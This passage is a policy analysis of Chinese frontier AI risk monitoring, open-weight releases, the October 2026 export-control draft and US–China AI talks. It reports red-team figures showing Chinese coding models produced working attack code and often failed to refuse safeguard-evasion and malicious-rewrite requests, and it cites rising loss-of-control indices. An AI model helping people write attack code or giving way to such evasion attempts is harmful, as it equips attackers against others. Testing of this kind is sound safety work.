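Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks how risks change between model generations. It gives each model a Risk Index in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first results in late 2025, the highest index recorded had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

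The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas. Since these families included some of the most capable models, the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as dangerous abilities. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, whose developers publish the weights of many of their models, spiked early and then declined.

This is only a rough comparison of open and closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic may have scored better because they invested more in safety training, whether or not they published weights. If the decline in the Chinese families' indices came from better refusals, the improvement would be dependable only in the hosted versions.

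The same caution applies to the next update. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

Concordia AI's August update was more alarming. It reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, less than four weeks earlier, and changes to the tests or the scoring could account for part of the increase. The increase does not by itself show that models became several times more dangerous in a few months, but it is still a reason not to rely on the laboratory's green cyber ratings from 2025.

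### How the results compare with other evidence

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research institute, published a less favourable assessment of Chinese open models in November 2025. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the academy rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

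In tests, non-experts who asked for harmful programs in ordinary language obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the output could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to get around their safeguards, and they resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

These figures are consistent with the laboratory's finding, four months earlier, that every model was green for cyber offence. The laboratory tested whether a model could carry out an attack, while the academy tested how readily a model would help a person prepare one. The academy's refusal rates are a best case for downloadable models, because users can alter those models to refuse less often.

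Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones help show how long any difference in danger might last. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to eight months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months for September 2026, based on the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and also cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate falls within AISI's range.

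Both estimates concern general capability, and the gap in cyber skills may be different. AISI found that in 2025 models began completing expert-level cyber tasks, which normally require more than ten years of experience. If open models also lag by eight months or less in cyber skills, they would have reached that level by August 2026 at the latest.

A lag of a few months gives defenders some time to use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can run an equivalent model without safeguards. The London signatories wanted developers to create such a lag deliberately. The current lag exists only because open-weight companies are behind, and it would disappear if one of them caught up.

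American analysts also view Chinese open models in terms of national rivalry. *Red Lines* (2026), a US think tank's risk assessment, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security. The companion framework instead asks developers to estimate how much additional danger a particular release creates for everyone.

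### Concordia's reports on China

Concordia also publishes *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of reports on Chinese research and policy that began in 2023. It is a main source on the subject for many foreign readers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the spring edition, described a fast-growing field. Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and eleven groups had produced a substantial share of them. The edition also covered diplomacy, including China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in 2023. The latest edition came out in July 2026 with an interactive website.

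Concordia has since begun to treat open weights as a separate subject. On 30 September 2026, its newsletter published "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", Gabriel Wagner's analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits. The companion framework, published in November, sets out Concordia's position in more detail. Tse and colleagues value open models for research, competition, privacy and access in poorer countries, but say that these benefits do not settle whether a developer should publish any particular frontier model.

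Concordia both takes part in Chinese AI safety work and reports on it. It co-wrote the main framework, runs the platform that rates companies' models, and wrote the companion with one of those companies, Z.AI. Wagner, who reports on the field for the newsletter, gave feedback on the companion. Tse and colleagues present the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of their approach in practice. These ties don't make Concordia's findings wrong, but its praise for that release is partly Z.AI's account of its own conduct.

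## Have Chinese policy and the official US–China talks followed?

Chinese policy has moved towards the scholars' concerns but adopted few of their methods. Xi Jinping now warns publicly about loss of control over AI, and in October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on some dangerous AI technologies. Under that draft, a company could still publish most models' weights with an automatic licence, without submitting a safety case. The United States and China have set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but have announced nothing on open weights. There is little evidence that the scholars' dialogues caused any of this.

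### Voluntary guidance and Xi's speech

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version sorts risks into finer categories than the 2024 edition and adds principles for grading them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the project. The drafters acknowledged that people could misuse open-source models, but the Carnegie Endowment found the framework's countermeasures thin. The framework is not binding, though Carnegie thought it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

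Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Donald Trump in Washington. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi used his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to call for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He argues that some observers misread the speech as a final decision in favour of open weights. Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and the phrase about open source comes from a 2017 national AI plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models.

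Xi ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control. Several specialists commented on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. She was less sure that he meant the same thing as the IDAIS scientists, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, both of which the scholars had asked for.

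### Why Beijing still allows open weights

The government has practical reasons not to restrict open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) puts the shortage of computing power first. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. When a Chinese company publishes weights, developers elsewhere can improve the model and run it on their own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Open release also spreads Chinese technology abroad. Developers have published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

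Cheung and Wang add a security argument. Ministries, banks and armed forces that hold a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. This is a good reason to give those users the weights, but a developer could do so privately, without publishing them.

Webster infers that Chinese officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since they have the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach large numbers of people in China unnoticed. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could. In July 2026, however, British and American government testers rated leading Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive cyber abilities.

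### Proposals for tiered governance

Several Chinese legal scholars want tiered governance (分级管理), with rules that grow stricter as a model becomes more capable or dangerous. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one such scheme at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with regulators. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would generally stay unpublished.

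Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of models whose weights companies would be barred from publishing. The list would include any model that could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. This is close to what the London signatories recommended for biology.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on this approach, but acknowledge that it was not yet in legislation.

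Reuters reported on 7 July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a Wire China article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the Reuters report. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that officials considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Twenty days after the Reuters report, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 online.

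### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the country's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft, announced in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The public could comment until 15 November.

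The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to search for software vulnerabilities. The prohibitions would also cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, according to the state-media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

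The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson gave reasons that the London signatories would recognise. Non-state or malicious groups could use such tools to attack critical infrastructure, and AI must always remain under human control. The spokesperson also said that China wanted to encourage open source, and explained how the rules would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
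|---|---|
| The company's own API, website or app | No export licence needed |
| A lightweight version on the user's device | No export licence needed |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence, granted almost on filing |
| The company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Other local deployment abroad | Export controls apply |

Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. The spokesperson used the broad term 开源 ("open source") and did not mention weights.

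A registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They must report who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. By 22 October, within six days of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a Yuyuan Tantian post described in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

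Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in October that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights, but Concordia AI called the controls "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its 29 October newsletter. The automatic licence and the two quick registrations support Concordia's reading for now. Chilukuri's view is plausible in the longer term, because the government could later stop granting automatic licences for open releases of the most capable models.

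Much also depends on how officials define the prohibited technologies. They might count a general-purpose model that can write malware as malicious-code technology, or they might ban only tools built for that purpose. If such models count, the automatic licence would not help their developers, since exporters cannot get a licence for a prohibited technology.

The draft also differs from the scholars' request for independent testing and a safety case before release. The registration form covers recipients and uses, and the ministry announced no test of what a model can do. The controls apply only to exports, so they would not by themselves require a safety check on a model that a company releases within China.

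### What Z.ai and Moonshot did

Z.ai has closer ties to the dialogues than most Chinese developers, since its chief executive and chief scientist each signed a statement in 2024. Its flagship model was closed at the time. The company switched to open release after DeepSeek became famous with an open-weight model in January 2025. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai product director, gave commercial reasons for the change: open release attracts attention, some users then pay for the hosted service, and American customers would not accept a closed service from a Chinese company.

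A senior engineer there told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security. The engineer reasoned that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is more convincing for rival states than for criminals, who can rent hardware and may need only one successful attack.

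Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, two months after the London statement. RANE described it as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the lower rating British and American testers gave it in July, though finding a vulnerability is only one step in an attack. If RANE is right, GLM-5.2 was the kind of model that the London signatories wanted developers to test before release and, if necessary, withhold.

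Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Concordia AI reported the staged release on 10 September, and by 22 October anyone could download the weights, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia sets out safety reasons for staging, but Z.ai may also have had a commercial motive, because staging gives a company some time in which nobody else can sell access to its model.

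Concordia reported that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber uses of Kimi by late October. The curbs could matter for users of Moonshot's own service, which was so popular that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3, according to Scientific American. But the curbs came too late to affect the copies of K3 that people had been downloading since July.

Some Chinese companies keep weights private for business reasons. ByteDance has never released the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the Qwen family. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted full release and managers who cared more about revenue. A later move towards closed models would therefore not prove that Chinese companies had become more worried about safety.

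### The talks between governments

American and Chinese officials first held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It achieved little, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes to different expectations. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two governments later agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

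The two governments then had little direct contact on AI safety until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, said the two countries should work together on AI development and governance.

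Progress over the summer was hard to see. Before the September summit, the former American diplomat Kimmel noted in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that details were scant and trust was low. Chinese state media had recently accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Neither restricts open weights, though officials may have discussed them in private. If someone misused a downloaded model, one government could use the incident channel to warn the other.

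Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The September outcome fits that description so far. China's Commerce Ministry announced its export controls the following month, with no matching American measure.

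### American disagreement over open models

The United States has no settled position to bring to such talks. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter calling open weights an important part of the foundation for American AI leadership. A similar letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that the risks are real and developers lose control of weights once they release them. On the other side, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape". Business interests are also involved, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while cheap open models compete with OpenAI's paid services.

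By July, the debate in Washington had turned to banning open models by country of origin, or labelling them. Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, points out that Chinese companies dominate open models. American restrictions would therefore mostly affect Chinese companies, and Beijing could easily see them as disguised trade policy.

The two governments have also tried to control different things. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model. China's October draft would leave foreigners free to use hosted Chinese models but regulate the transfer of the technology behind them. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Goujon and Reynolds describe two options for the United States, making deals with China or strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power. They consider a middle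 path more likely than either.

### Did the dialogues influence policy?

The best case for influence comes from the Carnegie Endowment's account of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute. According to Carnegie, Fu Ying, Yao and Xue built the network and, through Fu's and Xue's government connections, carried ideas about the gravest risks from international discussions into government. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* partly supports this account, describing how groups in China raised safety issues that then gained some traction with leaders.

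Some of the scholars' ideas later appeared in policy. In March 2024 the scholars asked governments to register advanced models, and in October 2026 China began registering certain AI exports. In April 2026 the London signatories warned about non-state groups with powerful cyber tools. Six months later, the Commerce Ministry cited the same danger as a reason for its controls.

But there are other plausible causes. Reuters reports that the abilities of models such as Mythos had made Beijing worry about cyberattacks. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern until those models approached the frontier. Arcesati thought that talk of restricting open models might come from a fear of losing know-how to foreigners. And the closest precedent for the draft's graded treatment, Chen Bing's proposal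 to the court roundtable, came from a domestic legal debate.

American diplomacy may also have mattered. In the ChinaTalk interview, a former Biden administration official recalled that the Chinese government gave the subject "a cold shoulder" at first but became more receptive after repeated American requests. The official thought Beijing had seen an opportunity to show leadership without giving up much.

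Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the 2025 framework, is sceptical of academics' influence in general, saying that many of their debates seem to have had little effect on policy. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, argues that outsiders should judge safety talk by observable conduct. By that standard, the record up to July 2026 shows little restraint, since the authorities allowed the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the London statement. The export controls and the staging of GLM-5.3 are changes in conduct, but neither shows who prompted it.

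Proving influence would take more specific evidence, such as an official crediting a dialogue or a rule copying a distinctive proposal. A requirement for safety cases like those in the Venice statement would be a good sign of influence. If Webster is right that Beijing has not made up its mind, the scholars cannot yet have settled its position.

The easiest link to trace is through a company, Z.ai. Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, and his organisation later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages before they published the framework in November 2026, so the advice may have shaped the release or only described what Z.ai had already chosen to do.
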